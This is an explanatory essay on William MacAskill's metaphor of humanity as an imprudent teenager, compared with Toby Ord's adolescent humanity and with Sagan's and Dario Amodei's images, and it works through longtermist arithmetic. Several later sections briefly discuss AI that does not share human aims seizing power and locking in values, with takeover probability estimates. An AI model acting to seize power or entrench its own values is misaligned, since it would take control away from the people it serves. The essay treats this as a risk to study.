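# Humanity as an imprudent teenager: William MacAskill's metaphor in What We Owe the Future

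## What MacAskill says about the teenager

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill compares present-day humanity to an imprudent teenager who has most of her life ahead of her and is already making choices that will shape the rest of it. His colleague Toby Ord had drawn a similar picture of an adolescent humanity two years earlier in *The Precipice*. When MacAskill's book came out, he was an associate professor at Oxford and was known mainly as a founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. His earlier work had largely focused on global poverty, through groups that raised money for things like bed nets against malaria. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a newspaper essay that covers much of the same ground as the book, he recalls that the thought of helping unknown people in the far future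 did not move him at first.

The book defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The first chapter opens with the case for it in three short sentences: "future people count", there could be very many of them, and people alive today can improve the lives they will lead. MacAskill regards these premises as simple and not very controversial. He illustrates the first with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the shards, the hiker has the same reasons to clear them up whether the injury would happen next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill claims only that future people matter significantly, not that they should always get equal weight, since family ties and debts of gratitude can give a person extra reasons to help those alive now.

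An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. William MacAskill's website lists engineered pathogens, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence among its sources. Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values governs the world for an extremely long time. MacAskill treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do as wide a range of tasks as a human can, at least as well, as the technology most likely to cause lock-in.

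### Three metaphors in the introduction

The teenager appears near the end of the introduction. MacAskill first asks his readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, in order of birth, so that everybody's interests become one person's. *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale's review of the book, calls this "an allegory, not an argument". On page 6, MacAskill then names three metaphors that he will use throughout the book, and the first is "humanity as an imprudent teenager". Most of a teenager's life is still to come, and her decisions now may affect all of it. When she chooses an education and a career, or weighs up a risk, she should consider the whole life ahead of her rather than the thrill of the moment.

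"Imprudent" is a well-chosen word. Philosophers use "prudence" for the care a person takes of her own future interests, so an imprudent person neglects those interests but need not be wicked or stupid. The 2023 German edition, *Was wir der Zukunft schulden*, uses *leichtsinnig*, which is closer to "careless" or "reckless" and puts more emphasis on danger than the English word, which also covers the teenager's neglected homework.

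The second metaphor compares history to molten glass. Society is still soft enough for people to blow into many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set. The result could be beautiful or deformed, or the glass could shatter. The third compares the path into the long-term future to a journey, which Naked Capitalism's *What We Owe the Future* (2023) describes as "a risky expedition into uncharted terrain". The travellers cannot tell exactly which dangers they will meet or where they will end up, but they can scout ahead, equip themselves and guard against the hazards they foresee.

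The metaphors of the teenager, the glass and the expedition each supply something the other two leave out. The teenager gives a sense of proportion, since her past is short compared with her future, and she has a stake in her choices because she will live with the results. Glass has no interests, and although an expedition's members care how it goes, that metaphor doesn't show how much of the journey is left. The teenager also makes the first premise of longtermism easy to accept. Almost everyone already agrees that a seventeen-year-old's later decades matter to her, but many people need persuading that they should care about strangers in the year 10,000.

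The glass metaphor adds a deadline. A student who picks the wrong subject at eighteen can often retrain at thirty, but nobody can reshape glass that has set without melting it again. MacAskill's historical example is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an ancient period in which rival philosophies competed and the culture could have taken many forms. By the time of the Song dynasty, he argues, the culture had become much harder to change. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period of openness. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how plastic a society is, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the present as an age of homogeneity and a single global culture. The objection to the glass metaphor is fair, but it weakens the teenager metaphor less, because a person whose character has formed early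 can still have most of her life left to lose.

The expedition metaphor adds that humanity does not know the terrain ahead. A teenager has parents and neighbours, and has seen what careers, illnesses and old age look like, but humanity has no older civilisation to watch. This is a gap in the teenager metaphor, which MacAskill starts to fill in the next chapter.

### A teenager who does not know how long she will live

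In Chapter 1, after discussing how long humanity might last, MacAskill returns to the comparison and writes, "This analogy understates my case." An ordinary teenager knows roughly how long she can expect to live, but humanity does not. He therefore imagines a teenager who may die within months, through an accident of her own making, or may live for a thousand years, and who cannot tell which.

The sums behind this are short. If there is a probability *p* that humanity survives for *T* more years, its life expectancy is at least *p* × *T*, even if every other outcome counts for nothing. Estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable run from about 500 million to 1.3 billion years. Taking the low end, MacAskill supposes a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long:

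0.10 × 500 million years = 50 million years.

He then supposes a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives until the last conventional stars form, over a trillion years from now, which gives a life expectancy of more than 10 billion years. He does not derive these probabilities from anything. He uses them to show that even a pessimist gets a very long life expectancy if they allow some real chance of a very long future.

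A life expectancy of this kind is an average that can be far from the likely outcome. Ordinary life expectancy is a better guide for a teenager in a rich country, where most people die within a couple of decades of the average age at death. In the first sum, nine futures out of ten could end almost at once and the average would still be 50 million years. Similarly, if the thousand-year teenager had a 90 per cent chance of dying this year and a 10 per cent chance of reaching a thousand, her life expectancy would be about a hundred years.

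MacAskill asks his readers whether, in the teenager's position, they would think seriously about the long life that might be ahead or ignore it. He clearly expects them to say they would think about it. Ignoring the future can be reasonable, as when someone with a terminal illness spends her savings, but the teenager can change her odds, because the early death would be an accident that she causes. If she might live a thousand years, each percentage point she takes off the chance of an early death adds about ten years to her life expectancy. The argument therefore depends on control as well as length, and if humanity could do nothing to change its chances, its enormous life expectancy would give it much less reason to be careful.

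A few lines later, MacAskill returns to the teenager. He writes that what people usually call long-term thinking looks ahead by years or decades. Even on a low estimate of humanity's life expectancy, he says, this is like a teenager who believes that thinking long-term means considering tomorrow but not the day after. The comparison is roughly accurate if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, of which *Homo sapiens* has used 300,000. A teenager with sixty years left has some 22,000 days. If the remaining 700,000 years are spread over those days, each day stands for about 32 years, so a government's thirty-year plan covers about one day of the teenager's life.

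### The skylight and the seat belt

The teenager on page 39 is MacAskill himself. Growing up in Glasgow, he liked to climb buildings. On one climb he put his foot through a skylight, and the broken glass nearly punctured his internal organs. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler interview from shortly before the book's publication, he said that he had almost died this way and that there was a lesson in it for humanity's long-term future. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, said the lesson was that people need to worry about existential risk, and MacAskill agreed.

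The book's version is more careful than that exchange. As a boy, MacAskill thought a fatal fall was too unlikely to worry about. Looking back, he says that his death "wasn't sufficiently unlikely", given how much he stood to lose, not that it was likely. Even a small risk can be too large if the possible loss is great enough. If, for illustration, one climb in a thousand kills the climber, and he is seventeen with sixty years to come, each evening on a roof shortens his expected life by about three weeks.

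MacAskill reasons about civilisation in the same way. According to Time, he puts the chance that it ends through extinction or collapse this century at 1 per cent or more, which he considers high given what would be lost. On the first of his life-expectancy calculations, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything takes away 500,000 expected years, more than the whole past of *Homo sapiens*. The climbing story supports the claim that small chances of ruin deserve attention, but it doesn't help estimate how small this one is. The danger of climbing buildings can be estimated by counting climbers and deaths. There is no such record for human extinction, so the 1 per cent figure has to rest on judgement about particular threats.

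On page 142, in the part of the book about safeguarding civilisation, which deals with extinction, collapse and stagnation, MacAskill describes a teenager who "speeds round blind corners, drunk, without wearing a seat belt". Speed and drink make a crash more likely, and the blind corners hide what she is about to hit. A seat belt would not prevent a crash, but it could help her survive one. This fits the book's distinction between preventing a catastrophe and being able to recover from one. For instance, MacAskill wants humanity to leave some easily reached coal and oil in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could industrialise again. The line is more or less a joke, but it describes someone much worse than the girl on page 6, who only needed to think further ahead about her studies.

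MacAskill also used the image to introduce longtermism to people who had not read the book. His August 2022 essay for BBC Future, *What Is Longtermism and Why Does It Matter?*, opens with it. *The Case for Longtermism* does not mention the teenager and instead begins with the reader living every human life in turn. Both openings present the fate of billions of separate people as the prospects of one person, with nearly all of that person's life still in the future. The teenager also has a reputation for bad judgement, which the person living every life does not.

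### Two kinds of teenage choice

The passages describe two kinds of decision. Some could end the teenager's life, as in the examples of the climb, the drunken drive, and the accident that kills her within months. Others determine what kind of life she will have if she survives, and the examples are education and career. Page 6 mentions both kinds together. After that, the passages about the teenager focus on the dangers, and MacAskill mostly uses the metaphor of molten glass to discuss the direction a surviving civilisation takes.

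The two sorts of choice call for different thinking. Nearly everyone agrees that falling through the skylight would be bad for the teenager, and she doesn't need a theory of the good life to stay off the roof. Choosing a career is harder because she needs some idea of what would make the next fifty years worthwhile, and at seventeen her idea may well be wrong. A longer future raises the stakes of both choices but doesn't make her any better informed about which career to choose.

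In the book's last chapter, MacAskill advises real people in that position to treat their career as an experiment, with hypotheses to test and revise, because nobody can know their best career at the outset. Time reports his estimate that a person could reasonably spend 5 to 15 per cent of a career, or about two to six years, learning and exploring. He doesn't apply this advice to the metaphorical teenager, though it suits her well enough. Exploring is only worthwhile for her if she can still change course afterwards. Humanity would lose that chance if it went extinct. It would also lose it through value lock-in, which could fix its course while leaving everyone alive.

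## Toby Ord's adolescent humanity, and how old humanity is

MacAskill's teenager does not know how long she will live, whereas Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, calculates humanity's age from a definite lifespan. By his count, *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts a million. If those million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". Ord is a philosopher at Oxford who founded effective altruism with MacAskill and others. He also used the comparison in 2020 in a talk for the website Edge and an article for the World Economic Forum.

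### Stronger but not wiser

Ord thinks humanity also behaves like a sixteen-year-old. In an Irish Times review of *The Precipice*, the environmental journalist John Gibbons quotes his description of an adolescent with fast-developing physical abilities, "lagging wisdom and self-control" and "an unhealthy appetite for risk". In the book's second chapter, Ord adds that the adolescent has a sudden surge of energy and cannot wait to try out each new power. Even when people talk about the long term, he says, they usually mean ten or twenty years, which is a moment in the life of the species. Humanity sometimes weighs the long term badly against the short term, but more often it doesn't consider the long term at all and runs into danger without noticing that it has decided anything.

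Her strength is technology, and on Ord's scale she acquired it very suddenly. If a million years make up an eighty-year life, each year of that life represents 12,500 years of history. The sixteen-year-old started farming less than ten months ago, discovered the scientific method twelve days ago and industry six days ago, and has had the atomic bomb for about two days.

Ord thinks wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". His first example is from the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 27 October 1962. American ships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, whose crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59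 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded the captain to surface.

Arkhipov was wise, but a possible nuclear war depended on which boat he had boarded, so the B-59 story is better evidence of a bad arrangement than of people having no wisdom. Ord also reports considerable moral progress, including wider rights for women and minorities, less acceptance of violence and, in the past sixty years, concern for animals and the environment. The wisdom he finds lacking is therefore narrower than moral improvement, and consists mostly of foresight and the ability to coordinate. Humanity's power has plainly grown, but the claim that its wisdom has fallen behind rests on judgement, because nobody can measure foresight or coordination the way physicists measure the yield of a bomb.

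In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord says that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as into developing them. Humanity fell far short of this standard when he wrote the book. By his figures, the world was spending tens of millions of dollars on reducing existential risk from AI and billions on making AI more capable.

Other people usually limit how reckless a real sixteen-year-old can be. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the World Economic Forum article, Ord observes that societies steer the young away from dangers they don't yet understand and grant them adult freedoms only gradually. He writes that humanity lacks "the luxury of a caring guardian" and will have to "grow up fast".

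A teenager's guardian knows the dangers from experience and can take away the car keys. Humanity has neither kind of help. In the Edge talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure …*, Ord says that people normally learn from catastrophes by sifting through the ashes, but nobody can do that after an existential one. Outside restraint is also weak. The Irish Times repeats his example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

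Ord's remedy is for humanity to build its own guardian. In the Edge talk he considers new international institutions, a political chamber to review laws on behalf of future generations, and even a constitution for humanity. This would be hard for an adolescent, who would have to design her own supervision while she still lacks self-control. People sometimes manage it, as when a gambler asks a casino to turn him away, but humanity has no outside party to enforce such a request.

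### Sixteen years, twelve days or five months

The sum behind the age of sixteen is:

age = 80 × (years so far ÷ total lifespan in years)

If humanity has existed for 200,000 years and will last one million, its equivalent age in an 80-year human life is 80 × 0.2 = 16. MacAskill's figure of 300,000 years so far gives 24. A 24-year-old has most of their life ahead of them but is no longer an adolescent, so whether the metaphor fits depends on which early fossils count as *Homo sapiens*. Ord allows that the species may be somewhat older than 200,000 years, and that one might also want to include some of its hominid ancestors.

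The choice of lifespan makes far more difference than the choice of starting date:

| Assumed lifespan | Age if 200,000 years have passed | Age if 300,000 years have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years (typical mammal species) | 16 years | 24 years |
| 2 million years (roughly *Homo erectus*) | 8 years | 12 years |
| 500 million years still to come | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1 billion years still to come | 6 days | 9 days |
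| 1 trillion years still to come | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |

Ord himself uses more than one of these rows. On page 3, with the Earth's remaining hundreds of millions of years in mind, he places humanity in its "earliest infancy". On page 21 humanity is sixteen, and further down the page he quotes a pioneer of rocketry who called the Earth humanity's cradle. The age of sixteen is based on an average species lifespan of a million years, which Ord doesn't expect humanity to follow. Humanity is not a typical species, he says, because it can destroy itself and can also protect itself from things that kill off other species.

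Treating an average as a lifespan has a further problem. If a species runs the same small risk of extinction every year, it has no old age, and after 200,000 years it can still expect as much time ahead as it could at the start. Ord's remark to Fitch that humanity would have "about a million years left" if it lasted as long as a typical species fits this way of counting. The total would then be 1.2 million years, and humanity would be the equivalent of a thirteen-year-old.

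Counting lives instead of years gives another answer, and it suits MacAskill's exercise of living through every human life. If 99.5 per cent of all lives are still to come, humanity is half a per cent of the way through an eighty-year life, which makes it about five months old. This does not require an enormous future. Ord estimates that about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the eventual total would have to be 20 trillion. A steady population of eight billion, living eighty years each, would supply the rest in about 200,000 years. Humanity's future would then be only as long as its past, so it would be forty years old measured in years, even though it would be five months old measured in lives.

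These differences hardly affect the basic case for prudence, which rests on a person having most of her life ahead of her and being able to lose it. She has 80 per cent of her years to come at sixteen, 70 per cent at twenty-four, and nearly all of them at twelve days old.

But the word "adolescent" implies more than a long future. A teenager is newly strong and not yet sensible, and the people around her can reasonably hope that she will settle down. A twelve-day-old baby cannot climb a roof or choose a career, and she depends on other people to survive. A woman of twenty-four who still drives drunk may not grow out of it.

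If the age is arbitrary, it gives no reason for that last hope. Parents expect a sixteen-year-old to calm down because they have seen other sixteen-year-olds do so, but no one has seen another humanity grow up. Ord doesn't rely on time to solve the problem either, since he expects the danger to rise from century to century unless people act. The length of adolescence also doesn't fit the danger he describes. He thinks the period of high risk will end within a few centuries, with humanity either safe or ruined. On the scale that makes humanity sixteen, three centuries are about nine days, which is too short a time for a teenager to mature.

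Ord's evidence about humanity's power and wisdom comes from nuclear weapons, near misses and neglected institutions. It would be just as strong if humanity were at the equivalent of age forty rather than adolescence.

### Four hours to the next election

In the Edge talk, Ord applies the same scale to politics. He says a four-year election cycle is like the next four hours of a person's life, and a visionary who thinks three cycles ahead is planning for half a day. Ord was speaking loosely. Four years divided by 12,500 is 2.8 hours, and three cycles come to a little over eight. For the cycle to last four hours, humanity's whole lifespan would have to be about 700,000 years. If humanity had 500 million years to come, the cycle would be equivalent to about 20 seconds.

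The comparison doesn't show that humanity is young. If humanity had only 10,000 years left, it would be seventy-six, and an election cycle would still be only about thirteen hours, because four years is a tiny fraction of the 200,000 already behind it. A person can reasonably think a few hours ahead when deciding what to cook for dinner, but doing so is imprudent when something done in those hours could kill her or commit her for life. Ord's complaint about elections therefore depends on governments having decisions of that kind to make.

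### Ord's adolescent and MacAskill's

Ord and MacAskill worry about somewhat different failings. Ord's adolescent has become strong too quickly and may get herself killed before she learns to control her strength. MacAskill focuses more on how much life his teenager has left, which is why he imagines her living for a thousand years, with a career to choose as well as accidents to avoid. His example of her driving drunk without a seat belt would fit easily into Ord's book, but his example of her thinking about her education has less in common with Ord's reckless adolescent.

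They overlap more than this suggests, however. In the second chapter, Ord says that an adolescent doesn't need a detailed plan for the rest of her life, but does need to bear its length in mind to judge which risks are worth taking and which abilities she should develop. This is close to MacAskill's advice about education. Ord also fears permanent tyranny as well as death. Still, his main concern is to keep her options open. The constitution he imagines in the Edge talk would keep humanity away from the edge of the cliff and leave it to decide later what sort of future it wants. MacAskill puts more weight on the possibility that humanity is already deciding this, perhaps without meaning to.

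Ord also uses the comparison to an adolescent to introduce what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence and patience in humanity as a whole. Sandberg (2025) examines this idea in detail in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*.

Ord published first, but that does not show that MacAskill took the image from him. In the Edge talk, Ord says he developed longtermism with MacAskill, but does not mention him in connection with the adolescent. They could have arrived at the image together or separately, and the idea of a species too powerful for its own good was around long before either of them wrote about it.

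### From Carl Sagan to Dario Amodei

Ord does credit one earlier writer, the astronomer Carl Sagan. The first chapter of *The Precipice* opens with a passage from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) about civilisations on many planets that discover science and suddenly gain the power to alter their worlds. Some set limits on what they may do and survive, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent, perish". Later in the chapter Ord quotes Sagan's view that humans have become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Neither passage mentions a teenager, but Ord's adolescent has the same mismatch between power and wisdom.

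The film of Sagan's novel *Contact* comes closer to the image of a teenager. An astronomer hopes to represent humanity to an alien civilisation, and a panel asks what one question she would put to the aliens. She would ask how they survived "this technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Adolescence here is a stage of technology, so the comparison doesn't depend on humanity's lifespan or age. The aliens are also the closest any of these versions comes to an elder who has already been through adolescence.

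Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, begins *The Adolescence of Technology* with this scene and wishes he had the aliens' answer. The essay came out on 26 January 2026 and is about 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026). Despite the title, the adolescent is humanity, not AI. Amodei believes humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts whether its social and political systems are mature enough to use it. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once. When he wrote the essay, he thought it could be only one or two years away.

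Amodei's version of the metaphor is much more urgent than MacAskill's. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage", a test that humanity will pass or fail within years. If humanity passes, it reaches an adulthood in which AI has helped to cure diseases and spread prosperity. Amodei says little about how long that adulthood might last, whereas MacAskill's main reason for caution is the length of the life ahead. Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb, but Amodei treats nuclear weapons as an earlier test and thinks the hardest one comes when a species learns to build machines that think.

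*Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a review from the UIC Law Library, compares humanity as Amodei describes it to a teenager who has just been given the keys to a supercar. A parent could withhold the keys until the teenager had passed her driving test, but here they come from a handful of AI companies, including Amodei's own, and their staff are part of the same untested humanity.

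As a boy, MacAskill could have stayed off the roof. Amodei thinks humanity has no such option with AI, because other companies would carry on if some stopped, and authoritarian states would carry on even if all the democracies stopped. He does think a modest delay is possible, because denying those states advanced chips could give democracies a few years to build the technology more carefully.

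## From the metaphor to longtermist priorities

MacAskill's comparison of humanity to an imprudent teenager combines several premises. He argues for each of them elsewhere in *What We Owe the Future*, and the comparison itself is not evidence for any of them.

| Part of the image | Premise | MacAskill's separate argument |
|---|---|---|
| Her long life ahead | The future could be vast | Tools, abstract reasoning and large-scale cooperation protect humans from threats that kill off other mammals |
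| Choices she cannot undo | Extinction or value lock-in could happen soon and would last | No species recovers from extinction, and AGI could preserve one set of values indefinitely |
| Her recklessness | Humanity neglects both dangers | Future people cannot vote, lobby or trade, so politicians and markets have little reason to consider them |
| The adult she may become | Civilisation could become safe and much wiser | Health, income and rights have improved greatly since 1700 |

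The metaphor leaves out a step in the case against extinction, because a teenager who dies loses her own future, whereas people who never exist cannot lose anything. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill accepted that preventing extinction does not benefit future people and only enables them to exist. He therefore needs the further claim that it is a loss if good lives never happen. He argues for this by symmetry: if we should not create a ten-year life of nothing but torture because it would be so bad, then the goodness of a wonderful life should count in favour of creating it. Many philosophers reject the symmetry, and MacAskill calls this one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy.

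Humanity's recklessness also has a different cause from the teenager's. She ignores her later life because of her temperament, which may improve with age, whereas humanity neglects its future because the people of 2300 cannot vote in today's elections. In the same interview, MacAskill guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources on protecting the long-term future, and said he would be very happy with 1 per cent.

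The metaphor's implication that humanity will reach adulthood has the weakest support. Life expectancy has risen from under thirty to seventy-three in two centuries, and extreme poverty has fallen from over 80 per cent of the world's population to under 10. But MacAskill also points out that France and England had almost no slavery by 1200 and later traded slaves on a massive scale. He says that a wonderful future is possible but doesn't claim that it is likely. Since most teenagers reach adulthood, the metaphor implies more optimism than he expresses.

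### Which choices last

To judge whether a choice matters in the long run, MacAskill weighs its significance, persistence and contingency. Time magazine explains these as how much better or worse the world would be, whether the change is reversible, and whether it would have happened sooner or later anyway. In a technical report, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder define significance as the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence as how long it lasts. Contingency can then be defined as the share of that time due to the choice, so that multiplying the three gives the value the choice adds.

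Suppose a campaign wins a legal right that improves the world by 3 units of value a year and lasts 1,000 years. Without the campaign, another movement would have won the same right a century later. The campaign is responsible for only 100 of the 1,000 years, so its contingency is 10 per cent:

3 × 1,000 × 0.10 = 300 units.

If nobody else would ever have won the right, the campaign would be worth 3,000.

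Contingency is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery, and he draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who called the British antislavery movement a historical accident. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, Brown took back the word "accident" in conversation because abolition had many causes and was not random. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, accepts that the campaigners ended slavery sooner, but he is unsure whether it would otherwise have survived until 1950, let alone until today. If it would have ended by 1950 anyway, the campaigners brought freedom little more than a century sooner, which is a great deal but not a permanent change to the future.

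Extinction does better on this test. Ord explains in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* that an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, would rule out any recovery, and is preventable. Lock-in needs more argument, because most things that look permanent are not. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for locked-in technologies and found almost no plausible examples. Someone who had to type for a million years, for example, would take the trouble to find the best keyboard. Values are harder to replace, because people judge any proposed change by the values they already have.

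### How AGI could keep one set of values in power

Even so, values do change. Rulers die and their successors want something else, children disagree with their parents, and outsiders invade or persuade. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove these causes of change. Software does not age, and its owners can store exact copies in many places, so an AGI could outlast any machine it runs on with its goals unchanged. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies that share its aims. They would never retire, so the government would not have to train a new generation that might think differently. If the government was also far ahead of its rivals, no outsider could force it to change.

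The lasting values might instead belong to a company, or to AI systems that had seized power. MacAskill separates an AI takeover from other extinction risks because the machines would carry on a civilisation of their own, so the takeover would affect which civilisation continues.

Schliesser finds this unconvincing. A paper that MacAskill relies on describes an institution that could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it. Schliesser thinks it is utopian to expect great powers to agree to this under the stress of climate change. He also observes that writing, MacAskill's earlier example of a technology that preserved ideas, led to many different ones. He is right that AGI would not lock anything in by itself and that someone would have to control it. But whoever controlled it might not need an agreement. In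 the 2022 interview, MacAskill worried that very fast progress could concentrate power in a single company or country, or in the AI systems.

MacAskill's advice, as Stein puts it in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, is to keep possibilities open for later generations, who will probably have more insight. He does not want well-meaning people to hurry to lock in good values. A well-meaning Englishman who fixed the world's values in 1700 might have kept slavery and the death penalty for sodomy, and MacAskill expects that people today are making mistakes of their own. Stein adds that openness is itself a controversial value and that later generations may regret it.

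The long reflection takes this advice furthest. It is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what a good future would be before committing to one. Wolfendale attacks the idea. MacAskill himself thinks it is unlikely to happen in full and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also acknowledges a paradox, which is that people would have to lock in some rules, such as free speech, to stop anyone from imposing their values while the discussion goes on.

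### Is this the formative period?

A teenager's choices matter partly because she makes them early. MacAskill's main evidence that humanity is at a similar stage is the speed of economic growth. The world economy barely grew for humanity's first 290,000 years. It grew by about 0.1 per cent a year in the agricultural era and by around 3 per cent a year in recent decades, so its latest doubling took nineteen years.

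MacAskill argues that the current rate of economic growth cannot last. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size in 10,000 years. There are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each atom would have to support about 10¹⁹ times the output of today's entire world. Schliesser does not see why the value people get from each atom should have a limit, but that value would have to become extraordinarily large for growth to continue at this rate. Fast growth is therefore probably a phase lasting thousands of years at most, during which people discover powerful technologies unusually quickly. In the metaphor, this phase is humanity's growth spurt. It shows that humanity is not yet fully grown, but not that the present period will decide its future.

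The philosopher Derek Parfit made the stronger claim that humanity lives "during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) had already argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that this is quite unlikely. He measured a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

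Strong evidence can overcome such odds, but MacAskill thought the evidence was weak. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the starting odds are one in a hundred million. Raising them to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies them by about ten million, whereas an ordinary positive result from a well-run medical trial multiplies the odds by about three. He also warned that people tend to overrate the importance of their own time. His example is Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that the chance to conquer the rival Chinese states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right, because the unification of China shaped much of what followed.

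MacAskill also argued that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women had a lesser moral standing than men. Such a person would have done more good by leaving money to the present than by spending it, and people today may be in a similar position. A teenager who expects to be wiser at thirty has the same reason to save. At 5 per cent interest, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Savings are no use to the teenager if she dies first, a risk MacAskill accounted for separately from his measure of influence.

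Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the question. Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and trillions of people follow. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, the million most influential people from now on are all alive today, so a given living person's chance of being one of them is at least one in 77,000. The same reasoning applies to MacAskill's thousand-year teenager, because if she dies this year, this year was certainly among the most important she had left.

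The argument of What We Owe The Future does not depend on this being the most influential time ever. In a note, MacAskill writes that the paper argues only against that claim, and that the case for an "enormously influential" time is very strong. That is enough to justify caution, but it leaves open how much humanity should do now and how much it should save for later.

### A century in a decade

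By 2025 MacAskill had moved much closer to Parfit's view. In the 2022 book he gave about a 30 per cent chance to faster-than-exponential growth this century and 35 per cent to stagnation, which he thought the most likely path. Three years later he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been comparing forecasts that assume the present is probably not special and broad trends will continue with forecasts based on the details of the particular case. The second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also had a new reason to think the next five to ten years were unusual, because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

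MacAskill's current research at Forethought considers what would happen if AI drove a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. He said in the interview that if the years from 1925 to 2025 had passed at that speed, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Human institutions would not have sped up to match. This is Ord's gap between power and wisdom on a much shorter timetable, but MacAskill illustrated it with a medieval king who has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons just after learning that he descends from monkeys. The king suits the problem better than the teenager because he is a grown man with settled habits and has no time to mature.

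MacAskill's priorities shifted too. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he says his views are close to the estimates that humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that a surviving future would be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are taken as exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best (0.8 × 0.1). Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of a surviving future would raise it to 16 per cent. In the book, the teenager mostly has to avoid accidents, but on these later figures she will probably live, and the greater danger is that she wastes most of her life.

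Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* counts an effect as a lasting influence only if it could easily have gone otherwise, would last about as long as the effects of extinction, and changes the expected value of the future in a predictable way. The last condition is hard for a change in values to meet, since the founders of religions and constitutions could rarely foresee what later generations would make of their work.

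### If the danger does not pass

The teenager is expected to outgrow her recklessness. The corresponding claim about humanity, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period, is called the time of perils hypothesis. The name comes from the passage by Sagan that opens Ord's first chapter.

Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI that does not share human aims. In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent. He later put the chance of survival at more than 80 per cent, which is consistent with a total risk close to Ord's.

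The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk can undermine the case for longtermism. If the risk in every century is *r*, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*

Ord's one in six gives five centuries. On the scale that makes humanity sixteen, the teenager has about two weeks to live.

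Now suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. The expected number of centuries rises to 5/6 × 10,000, or about 8,300. That gives the teenager another sixty-six years, so nearly all of her adult life depends on the fall in risk. MacAskill's larger numbers require an even steeper fall. To have a 10 per cent chance of lasting 500 million years, humanity would need an average risk of about one in two million per century.

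Whether risk later falls also determines how much safety work is worth. If people removed this century's risk entirely but later centuries stayed as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity's expected future would grow from five centuries to six. If risk was going to fall anyway, removing this century's risk would add nearly 1,700 centuries. MacAskill accepts this reasoning. He wrote in his hinge paper that if risk stays high indefinitely, the grounds for giving enormous value to reducing it "fall away".

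Parfit expected space settlement to make humanity safer, since people on other planets would survive an asteroid hitting the Earth. Thorstad replies that settlement offers little protection against the threats that account for most of the estimated risk. MacAskill largely agrees. He puts the chance of an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million a year, and thinks a hostile superintelligence would not find it much harder to kill everyone on two planets than on one.

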